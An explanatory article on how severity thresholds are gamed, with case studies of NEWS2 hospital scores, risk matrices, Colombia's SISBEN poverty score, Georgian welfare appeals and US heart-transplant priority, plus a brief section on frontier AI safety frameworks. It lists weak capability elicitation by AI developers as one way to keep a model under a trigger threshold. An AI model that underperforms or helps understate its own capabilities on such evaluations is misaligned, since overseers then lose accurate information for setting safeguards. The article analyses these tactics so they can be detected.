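# Gaming of severity thresholds in risk scoring and AI capability triggers

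## What a severity threshold is and how it can be gamed

A severity threshold is the level on a scale of seriousness at which a rule requires a different response. Hospitals in England use such thresholds to decide when a patient needs urgent attention. A nurse measures the patient's breathing rate, oxygen saturation, systolic blood pressure, pulse, temperature and level of consciousness, and gives each reading more points the further it is from normal. The nurse then adds 2 points if the patient needs extra oxygen, and adds up the points. Under the Royal College of Physicians' *National Early Warning Score (NEWS) 2* (2017), a total of 5 or 6 should prompt an urgent review by a ward doctor or acute-team nurse, and a total of 7 or more should prompt an emergency assessment by a critical care team. A single reading that scores 3 should also prompt an urgent review, even if the total is below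 5.

The score, NEWS2 for short, has four parts that recur in every case below. A severity scale is an ordered set of levels or scores meant to express how serious or risky a case is; here it is the range of possible totals. A threshold is a level at which a rule requires a different response; NEWS2 has thresholds at 5 and 7. A trigger rule states the response required at a threshold, such as "if the total reaches 5, call for an urgent review". The scorer is the person or body that places a case on the scale, here the nurse. A scale can be used without thresholds. For patients outside hospital, the Royal College of Physicians' *NEWS2 Additional implementation guidance* keeps the same scale but sets no thresholds for action, on the ground that they still need research.

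The College wants to know whether a patient is about to get dangerously worse. No instrument measures that directly, so NEWS2 relies on proxies, easy measurements that stand in for severity. The less closely a proxy tracks severity, the less useful the score is. The College advises against using the score for children under 16 and for pregnant women, whose bodies can respond differently to acute illness, and warns that it may be unreliable in patients with spinal cord injuries.

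### Why rules use sharp thresholds

A cut-off lets staff act quickly, without first discussing whether a 7 is bad, and it treats similar cases alike. Before the national score, hospitals used a variety of local ones, and staff who moved between them had to learn each new system. In *Experiences of current vital signs monitoring practices and views of wearable monitoring*, an interview study, a nurse who had doubted the need for a score came to value it for newer colleagues, who found that it helped them organise their thoughts. A cut-off still looks crude beside a good clinician's judgement, and the College tells staff that concern about a patient should always override the score when they think care needs escalating.

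Thresholds also make it easier to hold people accountable. If a chart shows a score of 7 and no emergency assessment, anyone can see afterwards that something went wrong, whereas a failure of judgement is much harder to identify. A threshold also commits people in advance, because they set it before they know which case will reach it or how inconvenient the response will be. This commitment is most useful when the person who must act would rather not.

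A threshold can turn a small difference in measurement into a large difference in response. Jackson, Woods and colleagues (2023), in *The quality of vital signs measurements and value preferences*, point out that on NEWS2 a temperature of 36.0 °C can score a point while one of 36.1 °C scores nothing. For a patient who already has 4 points from other readings, that tenth of a degree determines whether the response is a nurse's assessment or an urgent medical review. A score can also lead clinicians to disregard information it doesn't include. In the interview study, nurses described doctors who dismissed their worry about a patient because the early warning score was zero.

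### When a case is worth moving

When a small change in severity triggers a large change in the response, people have a reason to push cases across the threshold. Gaming here means changing a score, a case or a rule to obtain or avoid the response without a matching change in real severity. If a drug helps a patient recover and their pulse slows, the lower score that results is not gaming, because the patient's condition has improved.

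Suppose that getting a case across the threshold is worth B to someone who can influence its score, and that each point of movement takes k worth of money, effort, or risk of getting caught. Moving a case that lies d points from the threshold takes k × d, so the move is worthwhile when k × d is less than B, or when d is less than B/k. With B = 100 and k = 10, every case less than 10 points away is worth moving. Moving a case 4 points away takes 40 and leaves a gain of 60, while moving one 12 points away takes 120 and leaves a loss of 20.

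B depends on the response and k mostly on how hard the inputs are to fake, so neither has much to do with how serious the case is. A more generous benefit or a more burdensome safeguard raises B, which widens the range of cases worth moving. If better checking doubles k to 20, the range shrinks from 10 points to 5, which is why audits help. Graduated responses also help because they split one large B into several small ones.

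The model predicts bunching, which is an excess of cases just on the favoured side of a threshold and a shortage just beyond it. Taken literally, it predicts an empty stretch 10 points wide with cases clustered at its edge. Real data would be messier because some people will never cheat, some do not know where the threshold is, and a large lie is usually easier to spot than a small one, so k probably rises with distance.

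### Six moves

Nudging a number is only one way to do it. The examples here are schematic.

1. Alter the inputs: a family hides its refrigerator from a survey-taker, and its poverty score drops below the cut-off for a benefit.
2. Alter the case so that it meets the letter of the criteria: a doctor starts a treatment that the patient could do without, because patients on that treatment rank higher for a transplant.
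3. Use the exception route, that is, a route by which a case gets a level whose standard criteria it does not meet: a hospital petitions for top priority for a patient who is no sicker than others further down the list.
4. Choose the measuring model: a bank with two permitted ways of estimating the risk of its loans adopts whichever gives the lower figure.
5. Reinterpret or rewrite the threshold: a company whose product is about to reach a limit publishes a new definition of the limit.
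6. Measure weakly or not at all: an AI developer tests a system for an afternoon, without the tools its users will have, and reports a low score. (The effort made in testing to bring out the most a model can do goes by the name of elicitation.)

The simple model fits altered inputs best. It fits a rewritten threshold badly, because the effort of rewriting does not increase with each point between a case and the threshold, and a single rewrite can exempt every case at once. Rewriting also need not make scores bunch near the threshold, since it moves the threshold and leaves the scores unchanged. Weak measurement can lower all the scores together, which also produces no bunching. Bunching near a threshold is therefore a useful sign of gaming, but a smooth distribution does not rule gaming out.

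Most of these moves also have an innocent twin. Some patients deserve their exceptions, and some definitions really did need fixing.

### Telling gaming from error and judgement

Hospital scores show how hard it is to distinguish gaming from error. *'Errors' and omissions in paper-based early warning scores* (Clifton, Clifton and colleagues, 2015) examined 16,795 sets of readings from 200 surgical patients on one Oxford ward. The ward used an earlier score that alerted at a total of 4 or at a 3 in any one reading. Staff recorded no alerting score for 515 (a third) of the 1,554 sets that should have produced an alert. A missed alert saves everyone a call and a review, so gaming would produce roughly this pattern.

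Honest mistakes could also produce the same pattern, and the details suggest that they did. When a patient's total had stayed at zero for three or more rounds and then changed, staff mis-scored 55.3% of the first sets after the change, compared with 3.0% during the run of zeros. Staff probably expected another zero and wrote one out of habit.

Clifton and colleagues argue that some of the errors reflected judgement. They took the complete sets of observations in which staff had wrongly recorded no alert and looked at the next set for the same patient. In 73.2% of cases the next set correctly showed no alert, compared with 45.8% after alerts that staff had scored properly. They suggest that nurses could tell who was improving and let that influence the scores. If those cases are counted as correct, the share of missed alerts among complete sets falls from 30.0% to 8.0%. But at least part of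 the gap could arise without any foresight, because a total that only just reaches the alert level is easier to mis-add to something below it and is also more likely to drop back by the next set. The comparison pools barely alerting sets with badly alerting ones, so it can't show how much of the difference is skill, though it does show that a wrong score is weak evidence of a bad motive.

Even a spike in the data need not mean gaming. Jackson and colleagues examined 4.4 million sets of readings from four Oxford hospitals and found that 15.0% of all temperatures were exactly 36.0 °C. They estimated that staff had wrongly entered that value in about 11% of readings, whereas rounding affected only about 2% of blood pressures. They mention reluctance to record abnormal values that would require more action as one possible motive. But 36.0 °C can add a point on NEWS2, so a nurse trying to avoid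 extra work would have more reason to write 36.5 °C. The value was also much more common after a normal temperature than after an abnormal one (16.0% of readings against 5.7%), which fits a simpler explanation, that staff sometimes skipped the thermometer for patients who looked well. Such errors could be dangerous for a patient with an undetected fever, but they give little support to a charge of gaming.

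Mistakes tend to fall on both sides of a threshold, while gaming pushes scores to the side that is rewarded, so a one-sided excess is some evidence of gaming. It is not enough alone, because habit can also lean one way. The evidence is stronger if the excess follows the threshold when an institution moves it, or disappears when the reward does. Later outcomes can help distinguish gaming from defensible judgement. If scorers depart from the formal score because they know something relevant, their departures should predict what happens to the case better than the formal score does. A second scorer with no stake in the result can catch altered inputs. These tests work poorly when the suspected gaming is a change to the rule itself, because there may be only one decision and no distribution to study. The best evidence is then usually in documents, especially those that show whether the people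 who changed the rule already knew which side of the old threshold their case would fall on.

### Cases the scale did not foresee

Severity scales can also fail when nobody is gaming them. Their makers build them from past cases, in which certain features went together with severity. A new case type is one that was absent when the scale was built and whose features don't match its severity as the scale assumes. Severe cases may lack the listed features, and mild cases may have them.

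The early warning score NEWS2 was poorly suited to tracking severe COVID-19 because it records extra oxygen only as yes or no. A patient gets 2 points whether they need a little extra oxygen or a machine that supplies most of each breath as oxygen. *Trajectories of vital signs in patients with COVID-19* (Pimentel, Redfern and colleagues, 2020) followed 373 completed admissions in Oxford, 135 of which ended in death or led to intensive care or breathing support. In the days before that point, the median share of oxygen in the air these patients breathed rose from an estimated 35% to 75%, compared with a rise from 35% to 50% in patients with other viral pneumonias from earlier years. Blood pressure stayed normal and heart rate rose only a little, and the score climbed slowly towards its alert level while the patients deteriorated quickly. The Royal College of Physicians' *NEWS2 and deterioration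 in COVID-19* (2020) added a separate trigger alongside the score, under which any increase in a COVID-19 patient's need for oxygen should prompt a call to a clinician competent to decide on care.

NEWS2 was still useful for COVID-19. *National Early Warning Score 2 (NEWS2) on admission predicts severe disease*, a prospective cohort study, found that the score at admission appeared to predict severe COVID-19 and death in hospital better than other widely used scores. Some patients had very low oxygen without the fast breathing that usually goes with it. In *Prognostic value of National Early Warning Scores (NEWS2) and component physiology*, 57 of 1,071 first scores included the maximum 3 points for low oxygen saturation, and 28 of those 57 patients were breathing at a normal rate. But a 3 on any one reading is enough to require an urgent review, so these patients would still have qualified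 for one. The score seems to have been weak mainly at tracking patients who were already on oxygen.

NEWS2 has a close parallel to the opposite failure, although the patients involved were not new. Some people with chronic lung disease retain carbon dioxide, and their doctors aim for an oxygen saturation of 88–92%, which would be worrying in most other patients. The ordinary scale gives these patients points even when they are in their usual state, and the College acknowledged a concern that the original score might lead staff to give them too much oxygen. The 2017 revision gave them a separate oxygen scale. Scorers did not stand to gain in either example, and the evidence suggests that the scale failed without anyone gaming it. But a scorer who did stand to gain could exploit the same gap without falsifying any readings.

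### Categories that rank risks in the wrong order

Some scales put even familiar cases in the wrong order. A risk matrix is a table that combines ratings of how often something happens and how bad it would be into a priority, usually shown as a colour. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, showed that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards (for example, fewer than 10%), and that it can rate a smaller risk above a larger one. When frequent hazards tend to be mild and severe ones rare, a matrix can do worse than chance.

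Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, restate his counterexample. Let risk be frequency times severity, both on a scale from 0 to 1, and let the two trade off exactly, so that frequency = z − severity. The matrix has two categories on each axis. Low with low gives a low risk, high with high gives a high risk, and the mixed cells give a medium one. Put the dividing line at 0.5, count anything above it as high, and take z = 0.8:

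| Severity | Frequency | Risk (product) | Rating in the matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.16 | Low |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.15 | Low |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.12 | Medium |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.07 | Medium |
| 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.07 | Medium |

Every hazard in the low cell carries a risk of at least 0.15, which is more than any hazard in a medium cell carries. A manager who dealt with the medium hazards first would therefore leave the larger risks until later.

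Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009), a blog post that walks through the proofs, explains that the cause is geometric. Hazards of equal risk lie along a falling curve, while the borders between cells are vertical or horizontal, so the two can never coincide. A matrix can still meet Cox's weaker requirement that every red hazard be riskier than every green one, which rules out a red cell that shares an edge with a green one. Two similarly modest conditions leave only one three-colour scheme for a 3×3 matrix, with green along the left column and the bottom row, red in the top right corner, and yellow elsewhere.

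It is less clear how much this matters in practice. Vatanpour and colleagues tested a matrix on twelve infections that blood transfusions can carry, whose frequency and severity were negatively correlated (−0.81). Risks in the low category differed a thousandfold, but the matrix put the real infections in a sensible order. It misordered risks only after the researchers added hypothetical hazards from a curve fitted to the data. They concluded that the fault is real but had limited practical scope in this example, and that a matrix should inform decisions without driving them. A trigger rule built on a matrix goes against that advice, because the matrix then determines the decision.

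Cox's more important point for gaming is probably that the ratings in a risk matrix need subjective interpretation, and that different users may rate the same risk in opposite ways. When a category depends on a judgement that no outsider can check, k is close to zero and nearly every case is near enough to the threshold to be moved across it. An observer would also struggle to prove gaming, since an honest colleague might have given the same rating.

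### Frontier safety frameworks

Developers of artificial intelligence have also adopted trigger rules. A frontier safety framework is a published policy in which a developer of the most advanced ("frontier") AI systems ties safeguards to its models' dangerous capabilities. It relies mainly on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the framework, or a law, requires more safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of a developer that commits to stronger security, release controls and real-time monitoring if a model can meaningfully help novices to create and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with such policies in December 2025, nine of them with capability thresholds, in its survey *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety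 Policies* (2025). The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) notes that many of the measures are voluntary, but California's Senate Bill 53 obliges large developers to publish a framework, describe how they define and assess their thresholds, and comply with it. The European Union's code of practice calls for signatories to set measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. Usually the developer writes the scale, scores its own model and bears the cost of the response. METR found that seven of the twelve policies commit to full elicitation, meaning tests that try to bring out all of a model's capabilities, and that all twelve provide for their own revision.

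## Colombia's poverty score and the published cut-off

Colombia ranks households by poverty with a system called SISBEN, and its welfare programmes use the ranking to decide whom to help. In the first version, used from 1994 to 2003, scores ran from 0 for the poorest families to 100 for the least poor, so a family needed a low score to get help. *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (Camacho and Conover, 2011) showed that when local officials received the scoring formula, a sharp break appeared in the distribution of scores exactly at the cut-off for benefits.

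### From an interview to a score

The central government wrote the questionnaire and supplied the computer program that calculated the scores. Municipalities decided when to hold interviews, sent interviewers door to door in the poorer neighbourhoods, and processed the answers. An urban family that scored 47 or less could get subsidised public health insurance. After 2002 the score also governed access to housing improvements, food for the elderly, education subsidies and other programmes.

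The score was a sum of points for about 24 answers, in four groups. The web appendix to Camacho and Conover's article prints the full scoring table, which gives the following result for an invented family:

| Group | Answers | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Education | Main earner finished primary school, is self-employed and has no social security; household averages 4 to 5 years of schooling | 6.44 |
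| Housing | Brick walls, zinc roof without a ceiling, cement floor, four basic appliances but no washing machine | 18.28 |
| Demographics | Some children; about half the family employed; one room for every two people; income per head 30% of the minimum wage | 5.65 |
| Utilities | Mains water, toilet connected to a sewer, refuse collection | 17.36 |
| Total | | 47.73 |

This family narrowly misses the cut-off. If it hides one of its four appliances, it loses 0.93 points, and its new score of 46.80 qualifies it for insurance. An official who knows the table can get the same result by entering a different answer, even without the family's knowledge.

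### Interviews before elections, then a break at 47

In the working paper that preceded their article, Camacho and Conover (2010) analysed the records of about 18 million people in urban areas, roughly 40% of Colombia's population. In the early years, many Colombians believed that an interview was enough to qualify for benefits. Mayors could therefore win goodwill just by arranging interviews, and the number of interviews jumped before mayoral elections, most visibly before the 1997 election. Camacho and Conover call this strategic but not necessarily corrupt. It was also not gaming, because an early interview did not change a family's score.

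Some time after July 1997, the national planning department explained the formula to municipal administrators in a presentation and a pamphlet. Over the same period, people learned that they needed a low score as well as an interview. After 1998, interviews no longer spiked before elections, but far more people scored just below 47 than just above it.

From 1994 to 1997 the estimated break at 47 never exceeded 0.08, statistically indistinguishable from zero. It was 0.87 in 1998, peaked at 1.68 in 2001 and was still 1.55 in 2003. The unit appears to be percentage points of that year's interviews, as in the paper's histograms, where even the most common scores account for only a few per cent each. Camacho and Conover's rough estimate is that about 3 million people, in a country of about 40 million, had their scores changed between 1994 and 2003. That is about a third of the number who should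 have qualified according to household surveys. They put the financial impact at about 7% of the health and social security budget.

### How a density test works

A density test measures whether a distribution of scores breaks at a threshold. Suppose that a town's families fall into one-point bands around the cut-off as follows (the numbers are invented):

| Score | 43–44 | 44–45 | 45–46 | 46–47 | 47–48 | 48–49 | 49–50 | 50–51 |
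|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Families | 1,060 | 1,100 | 1,140 | 1,180 | 820 | 860 | 900 | 940 |

The analyst fits a line to the four bands below the cut-off. The line rises by 40 families per band and would reach 1,200 at a score of 47. A separate line through the four bands above the cut-off gives 800 at 47. Families who score 46.9 should be about as common as families who score 47.1, so without interference the two lines should meet at 47, but they are 400 families apart.

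Chance alone will always produce some gap, so the analyst also estimates the gap's standard error, which is how large a gap random variation would typically produce. If the standard error is 50, the observed gap is eight times as large, and chance rarely produces a gap much more than twice the standard error. Real tests usually fit curves and give more weight to scores closest to the cut-off, but the logic is the same.

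The gap can overstate or understate the number of families whose scores moved. Each family that moves from just above the cut-off to just below it lowers the count above by one and raises the count below by one, so 200 such moves would open a gap of 400. A family whose score drops from 60 to 31 hardly affects the gap, because neither score is near 47.

The test also assumes that scores from honest answers would be smoothly distributed at the cut-off, and Camacho and Conover checked this. The formula allows about 16 billion combinations of answers, and when they counted how many lead to each score, they found no jump at 47. They then calculated scores from national household surveys of 1993, 1997 and 2003, in which respondents had nothing to gain from looking poor, and those distributions were smooth too. Colombia's 1999 recession would have lowered scores generally, without piling them up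 on one side of 47, and the 2003 survey showed no lasting break. They also did not find that interviewers had moved to markedly poorer places over time.

So the scores almost certainly moved because of the cut-off. The test can't show who moved them, or whether the families needed the help.

### Did officials move the scores?

Families could have cheated, and Camacho and Conover mention stories of people who hid their possessions or borrowed children for the interview. Camacho and Conover also recalculated the scores from the recorded answers, and the break at 47 remained, so in most municipalities nobody had simply typed over the final score. The false information was already in the answers, but the recalculation can't show whether families had lied or officials had edited the file.

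Repeated answers are clearer evidence that officials were involved. Camacho and Conover looked for municipalities and months in which an unusually large share of families exactly matched another family's scores in all four groups. They flagged about 415,000 people, of whom 97% scored below 47, compared with about half of the people in the 1993 household survey, and 91% were interviewed after 1997. In one municipality, the records show interviews with about 45,000 people from different neighbourhoods on a single day, all of whom scored 31. The records list the same schooling, earnings and possessions for all of them, and the same supervisor, coordinator and data-entry person. It is hard to see how families across a town could have arranged that, or how the supervisor could have missed it. A density test at 47 would not have detected these records, because 31 is too far from the cut-off.

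But 415,000 is only about a seventh of the estimated 3 million. For the rest, the case against officials relies on timing and politics. If many families exaggerated their poverty without knowing the formula, their scores would fall by haphazard amounts, shifting the whole distribution to the left. They would have trouble landing just below 47. The break appeared the year after officials received the formula, which suggests somebody was using it.

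On the politics, Camacho and Conover model a mayor who can win votes either by arranging interviews or by lowering scores. The share p of people above the cut-off whose scores the mayor lowers is

p = ψφRb(1 − F)/c

where R is what winning is worth to the mayor, b is what a lower score is worth to a voter, 1 − F is the share of people above the cut-off, and c reflects how costly it is to cheat. The terms φ and ψ are larger when a small favour is more likely to swing votes and the election. Giving officials the formula reduced c, so cheating became a better buy than extra interviews. A closer race raises ψ, so the model predicts a larger break where elections are competitive. (Mayors could not serve consecutive terms, but they had parties to help and later posts to run for.)

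The data fit this prediction. In the six months before an election, the break was about 0.18 standard deviations larger for each one-standard-deviation increase in competitiveness. Competitiveness had no detectable effect on the break in the preceding six months, or in the same months a year earlier, as one would expect if the cheating was meant to win votes. The estimate comes from only 132 observations, so its exact size is uncertain.

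The evidence on oversight is weaker. In Camacho and Conover's final estimates, reported in the web appendix, municipalities with more community organisations or more newspaper readers had smaller breaks, but a one-standard-deviation increase in either was associated with a reduction of only about 0.03 to 0.07 standard deviations. The municipalities may also differ in other ways, and the newspaper figures date from 2004, after the period studied.

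The evidence supports the view that scores were gamed, and that officials did it in the most blatant cases. It is unknown how the remaining cases divide between officials, interviewers and families. Camacho and Conover acknowledge that it is also unclear whether the gaming left the country worse off. Lowering scores did some good if the extra beneficiaries were truly poor and the formula had misjudged them, but if they got in through political connections, they took money that could have gone to poorer people.

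### What Colombia changed

Colombia began to replace the index in the early 2000s. The second version, in use from 2005, had a new questionnaire and a new, secret formula. The government also limited interviews and new benefits before elections in certain municipalities. A secret formula makes it harder to aim just below a cut-off, but it also stops families from checking their own scores.

Gaming continued in other forms. The new formula took account of the official grade of a family's neighbourhood. People asked interviewers to record a lower grade, and there were no controls to prevent this, according to *Declaración de importancia estratégica del Sistema de Identificación de Potenciales Beneficiarios* (2016), a policy document from Colombia's National Council for Economic and Social Policy (CONPES). People could presumably guess that a lower grade would help them without knowing the formula.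 Camacho and Conover also cite *Bondades y Limitaciones de la Focalización con Proxy Means Tests* (2008), a central bank working paper, as evidence that individuals manipulated the second version.

The third version, in use from 2011, dropped the neighbourhood grade and let each programme set its own cut-off. In the main cities these ranged from 23 to 62. Separate cut-offs removed the incentive to game a single threshold at 47, but a score under 30 still qualified people for nearly every national programme. By the end of 2015 the number of people scoring under 30 had grown by 13% a year, while the whole register grew by 4.4% a year and the group between 30 and 50 shrank. Over the same years the share of Colombians in income poverty fell from 34% to 28%.

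Some of that divergence may have innocent causes. The formula's weights came from the 2005 census, and 74% of the people on the register had information last updated in 2011 or earlier. Families whose lives had improved were afraid to report it in case they lost their benefits. That fear would keep old scores low, but it doesn't explain why so many answers changed in ways that lowered scores. CONPES describes one family whose score fell from 12 to 5.1 after it reported moving from a house to a single room, with no other changes. Another family's score fell from 13.7 to 1.9 after it reported a larger household and changed one member's education from secondary to primary school, although a person's level of education can't go down. One type of housing made up at most 7% of homes in household surveys but between 24% and 43% in the register, depending on the area. The register covered most of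 the country, so the fact that people on it were poorer than average probably explains little of that difference.

The software made secrecy difficult in any case. Municipalities could calculate a preliminary score before sending their data to the national planning department (DNP), so local staff and residents could find out which answers lowered it. Half the points depended on eight variables, so those answers can't have been very hard to find.

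DNP's *Aprobada reforma al Sisbén para hacer justicia social* (2016), a press release, counted 35.8 million valid records and 384,000 *colados* (queue-jumpers), whom it described as having scores far too low for their real circumstances. That description is probably unfair to some of them. The planning department found these cases by comparing the register with two other databases, and CONPES reports that at about the same time those comparisons had led to the suspension of 150,635 people who had died. A family that fails to report a death may be protecting its score or may simply have put off reporting it. But two databases would miss most false answers about housing or education, so 384,000 is not an upper limit on cheating. Residents had reported 62 irregularities in the previous year, none of which had led to legal consequences.

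For the fourth version, the government planned to estimate each household's capacity to earn income as well as its living conditions, and to check answers against 24 databases. It also planned to penalize both officials and residents, and to pause the new round of interviews from January to July 2018 to prevent manipulation during the elections.

The government also proposed to guarantee some benefits for a fixed period even if a family's score rose, which would give families less reason to hide improvements in their circumstances. The fourth version dates from 2020, according to a presentation published by CEPAL, the United Nations' economic commission for Latin America. This version sorts households into four groups, from extreme poverty to not poor, according to the city government's guide for residents of Cali (Alcaldía de Cali). It was still in force in January 2024, according to a government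 memorandum carried by Ámbito Jurídico (2024). The 2016 documents predate the first interviews, so they are evidence of what the government intended but can't show whether the new checks reduced gaming.

### Georgia: asking for another score

Scores can also bunch because people choose when to be scored again. Since 2015 the country of Georgia has paid cash benefits to poor households according to a score based on an interview with its Social Service Agency. As in Colombia, a lower score brings more help, and the payment drops sharply at a score of 65,000. A household that thinks its score is wrong can request a new interview after a year. The agency can suspend payments if it finds that a household has hidden information.

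*Welfare Eligibility Manipulation* (McConnell and Millán-Quijano, 2022) compares households' first and final scores. The distribution of first scores was smooth around the cut-off of 65,000, with no significant break in a density test (p = 0.125). The final scores bunched just below the cut-off (p = 0.001). About 10% of households just below the cut-off requested a new interview, compared with about 30% of those just above it. The rate of new interviews initiated by the agency did not jump at the cut-off.

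McConnell and Millán-Quijano count a request for a new interview as manipulation, which is a broad use of the word. Requests can produce bunching even if everyone tells the truth, because interviews are imprecise and households just above the cut-off have more to gain from a second one. Suppose that 1,000 households score just above the cut-off and 1,000 just below, and that 300 of the first group and 100 of the second ask for a new interview. If half of those who ask then score on the other side, 150 households move down and 50 move up, which leaves 900 above the cut-off and 1,100 below.

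Two further findings fit this reading. First, the chance that a new interview lowered the score did not jump at the 65,000 cut-off, and neither did the chance of a penalty. If households just above the cut-off had been lying much more than those just below, we would expect at least one of these to jump. Second, the households that asked for a new interview because of the cut-off were relatively poor, even within a group whose total income was around 100 US dollars a month. Some may well have hidden assets, but the evidence mainly suggests that households used a legitimate appeal selectively, and some of those appeals probably corrected real mistakes.

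## Heart transplant priority in the United States

A hospital in the United States can move a heart patient up the transplant waiting list without recording anything false, because many levels of the national urgency scale depend on which treatment the patient receives, and the patient's own doctors choose the treatment. In Colombia, by contrast, lowering a family's score required a wrong answer.

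The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) sets the rules for distributing donor hearts. Hospitals list their own patients and report the measurements and treatments that determine each patient's level, or "status". More urgent patients generally get offers first. A doctor who helps their own patient by moving them up the list disadvantages another patient, whom the doctor will probably never meet.

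### From three levels to six

From 1999 until October 2018, the priority scale had three levels, with 1A for the most urgent patients, followed by 1B and 2. *Bridging Over Troubled Waters* (James and Smith, 2024) reports that patients at 1A received 34% of transplanted hearts in 1999 and 54% in 2008, and that the number of candidates at that level rose fivefold between 2006 and 2015. By then, 1A included patients with very different risks. Mortality on the waiting list ranged from 4.8% among patients with an infected implanted heart pump to 35.7% among patients on ECMO, a machine that pumps and oxygenates the blood outside the body.

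A rule for patients with implanted pumps probably added to the crowding. Many patients with early pumps died soon after the operation, so OPTN let pump patients spend their first 30 days at 1A. It kept the 30 days after improved care had removed the original reason for them, and from 2002 it let doctors choose when to use them, so a patient could hold the highest priority while living at home.

The six-level system took effect on 18 October 2018. It split 1A into statuses 1, 2 and 3, and moved patients with stable implanted pumps down to status 4. A presentation for patients on the website MyLVAD lists the qualifying treatments, of which these are the most important here:

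| Treatment | Status |
|---|---|
| ECMO, for up to 7 days | 1 |
| Balloon pump in the aorta, or a pump threaded in through a blood vessel, for up to 14 days | 2 |
| Several inotropes (drugs that strengthen the heartbeat), or one at a high dose, with continuous monitoring | 3 |
| Inotropes without that monitoring | 4 |
| Stable implanted pump | 4, or 3 for 30 days of the doctors' choosing |

James and Smith point out that no standard criteria govern when to start these treatments. For the same patient in cardiogenic shock (a heart too weak to supply the body with blood), one doctor might have good reasons to use drugs and another to use a balloon pump. The drugs would put the patient at status 3, and the pump would put the patient at status 2.

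OPTN tried to limit this freedom in the new rules by defining shock with three measurements: a cardiac index (blood pumped per minute, relative to body size) below 2.0, a systolic blood pressure below 90, and a pressure above 15 in the vessels that feed the left side of the heart. OPTN (2016) also proposed limiting a level earned by certain treatments to 14 days, unless an implanted pump was unsuitable and an attempt to wean the patient off the treatment had failed. These tests restrict who can qualify, but the choice of treatment for a patient in shock still determines the level.

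### What changed after October 2018

Balloon pumps became far more common. *Waitlist mortality and post transplant survival* (White, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses national registry data to compare high-urgency patients from July 2014 to July 2018 with those from January 2019 to January 2023. High urgency meant status 1A in the first period and statuses 1 to 3 in the second. The study excluded anyone who had been on ECMO while waiting.

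| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Balloon pump at listing | 15% | 33% |
| Balloon pump at transplant | 12% | 42% |
| Median wait before transplant | 71 days | 19 days |
| Died or deteriorated on the list within a year | 19% | 7% |
| Survived three years after transplant | 86% | 85% |

White and colleagues interpret the increased use of pumps and drugs as a sign that the later patients were sicker. But a pump is a treatment rather than a measure of illness, and the other measurements hardly changed. In both periods, the median bilirubin at listing (a blood marker that rises when a failing heart damages the liver) was 0.7 and the median cardiac output was 4 litres a minute. The share of patients on a ventilator fell from 7% to 2%. The comparison is imperfect because pumps can improve some of these readings, but it gives little reason to think that sicker patients explain the change.

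Some of the increase would have happened even if doctors had not changed any treatments. The reform moved patients with stable implanted pumps out of the high-urgency group and put patients with balloon pumps near the front of the waiting list. That alone would have made balloon pumps more common among high-urgency patients and heart recipients.

Intensive care units offer a better comparison because they treat patients in shock whether or not they are on a transplant list. At US transplant centres, doctors used temporary mechanical support in 32 of 126 admissions for shock from worsening heart failure before the reform (25.4%) and in 52 of 122 in the year after it (42.6%). In other cardiac intensive care units, the share stayed at about 24%. A better device or a shift in medical opinion should have affected both groups. The numbers are small and the effect size is uncertain, but the new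 transplant rules are the obvious explanation for the difference.

*The Impact of the New Heart Allocation Policy* (Chung, Anderson and colleagues, 2020) found the same pattern on the waiting list. Centres listed more patients with ECMO, balloon pumps and exception requests than expected, and fewer on inotropes. As a result, there were more high-priority listings than OPTN had planned for. The forecasts for the reform had assumed that doctors would keep treating patients as before, although practice had also shifted after the previous major rule change in 2006.

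Hospitals very probably changed treatment in response to the rule, but it is much less clear how many of the extra pumps were medically unnecessary. A doctor who is torn between drugs and a pump can reasonably choose the pump because it moves the patient up the waiting list. Getting a heart seven weeks sooner helps the patient a great deal, even if the pump does little for their circulation. The choice still games the scale, because the patient rises a level without having become any sicker.

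The reform can't be given full credit for the shorter waits and fewer deaths. White and colleagues had no control group, and James and Smith note that the supply of hearts also grew, through wider use of donors with hepatitis C, donation after the heart has stopped, and more deaths from overdoses. The fall from 19% to 7% is also in deaths per patient, and someone who waits 19 days has less time in which to die than someone who waits 71. *A Comprehensive Review of the 2018 United Network for Organ Sharing* gives deaths per year of waiting, which accounts for this difference. Among the most urgent patients, that rate fell by 18%, from 139 to 114 per 100 patient-years. The two figures cover different groups, but comparing them suggests that much of the fall in deaths in White and colleagues' study came from shorter waits.

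### The exception route

A doctor can also request an exception if they believe a patient's case is as urgent, and the potential benefit as great, as for other patients at the higher level. A regional review board votes on the request. Since 2018 these boards have judged requests from outside their region, so hospitals no longer depend on the votes of nearby hospitals.

OPTN hoped that six levels with fuller criteria would reduce the need for exceptions. Instead, exception requests rose from 3.4% in 2015–2018 to 17.8% in 2018–2021, and the share of recipients with an exception at transplant rose from 10% to 32%, according to figures cited in *Are exceptions justified in the current heart allocation system?* (Coemans, Musunuru and colleagues, 2023). *High Rate of Transplantation Before Review of Status Exception Requests* (Ahn, Nakayama and colleagues, 2026) reports more recent estimates that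 about 30% to 40% of listings have exceptions.

The patient gets the higher priority level as soon as the hospital applies. If a hospital asks on Monday to move a patient from status 4 to status 2, the patient is at status 2 that day. The board typically receives the request on Thursday, so the patient could receive a heart on Wednesday, before any review. The first reviewer has up to three days to vote, an alternate may take another four, and then the other members vote. If they refuse, the hospital can appeal, and the patient stays at status 2 in the meantime.

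Ahn and colleagues found that hospitals added 30,369 adults to the list between October 2018 and May 2025 and requested exceptions for 11,508 of them. The boards approved 96.9% of the requests. Of the patients with requests, 3,007 (26.1%) received a heart before the board received the application. Assuming the boards took three days to decide after receiving an application, 4,995 (43%) received a heart before the decision.

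In that first interval, 174 patients received a heart on a request that the board later refused. Of the 86 who had moved up to status 2, 43 would otherwise have been at status 4 and 24 at status 6, the lowest status. Ahn and colleagues traced 163 of the 174 hearts and estimated that they could have gone to 11,374 other candidates, 163 of whom died or became too ill for a transplant within six weeks. Each heart could have gone to only one person, so the refused requests displaced at most 163 recipients, and most of the candidates passed over would not have received that heart anyway.

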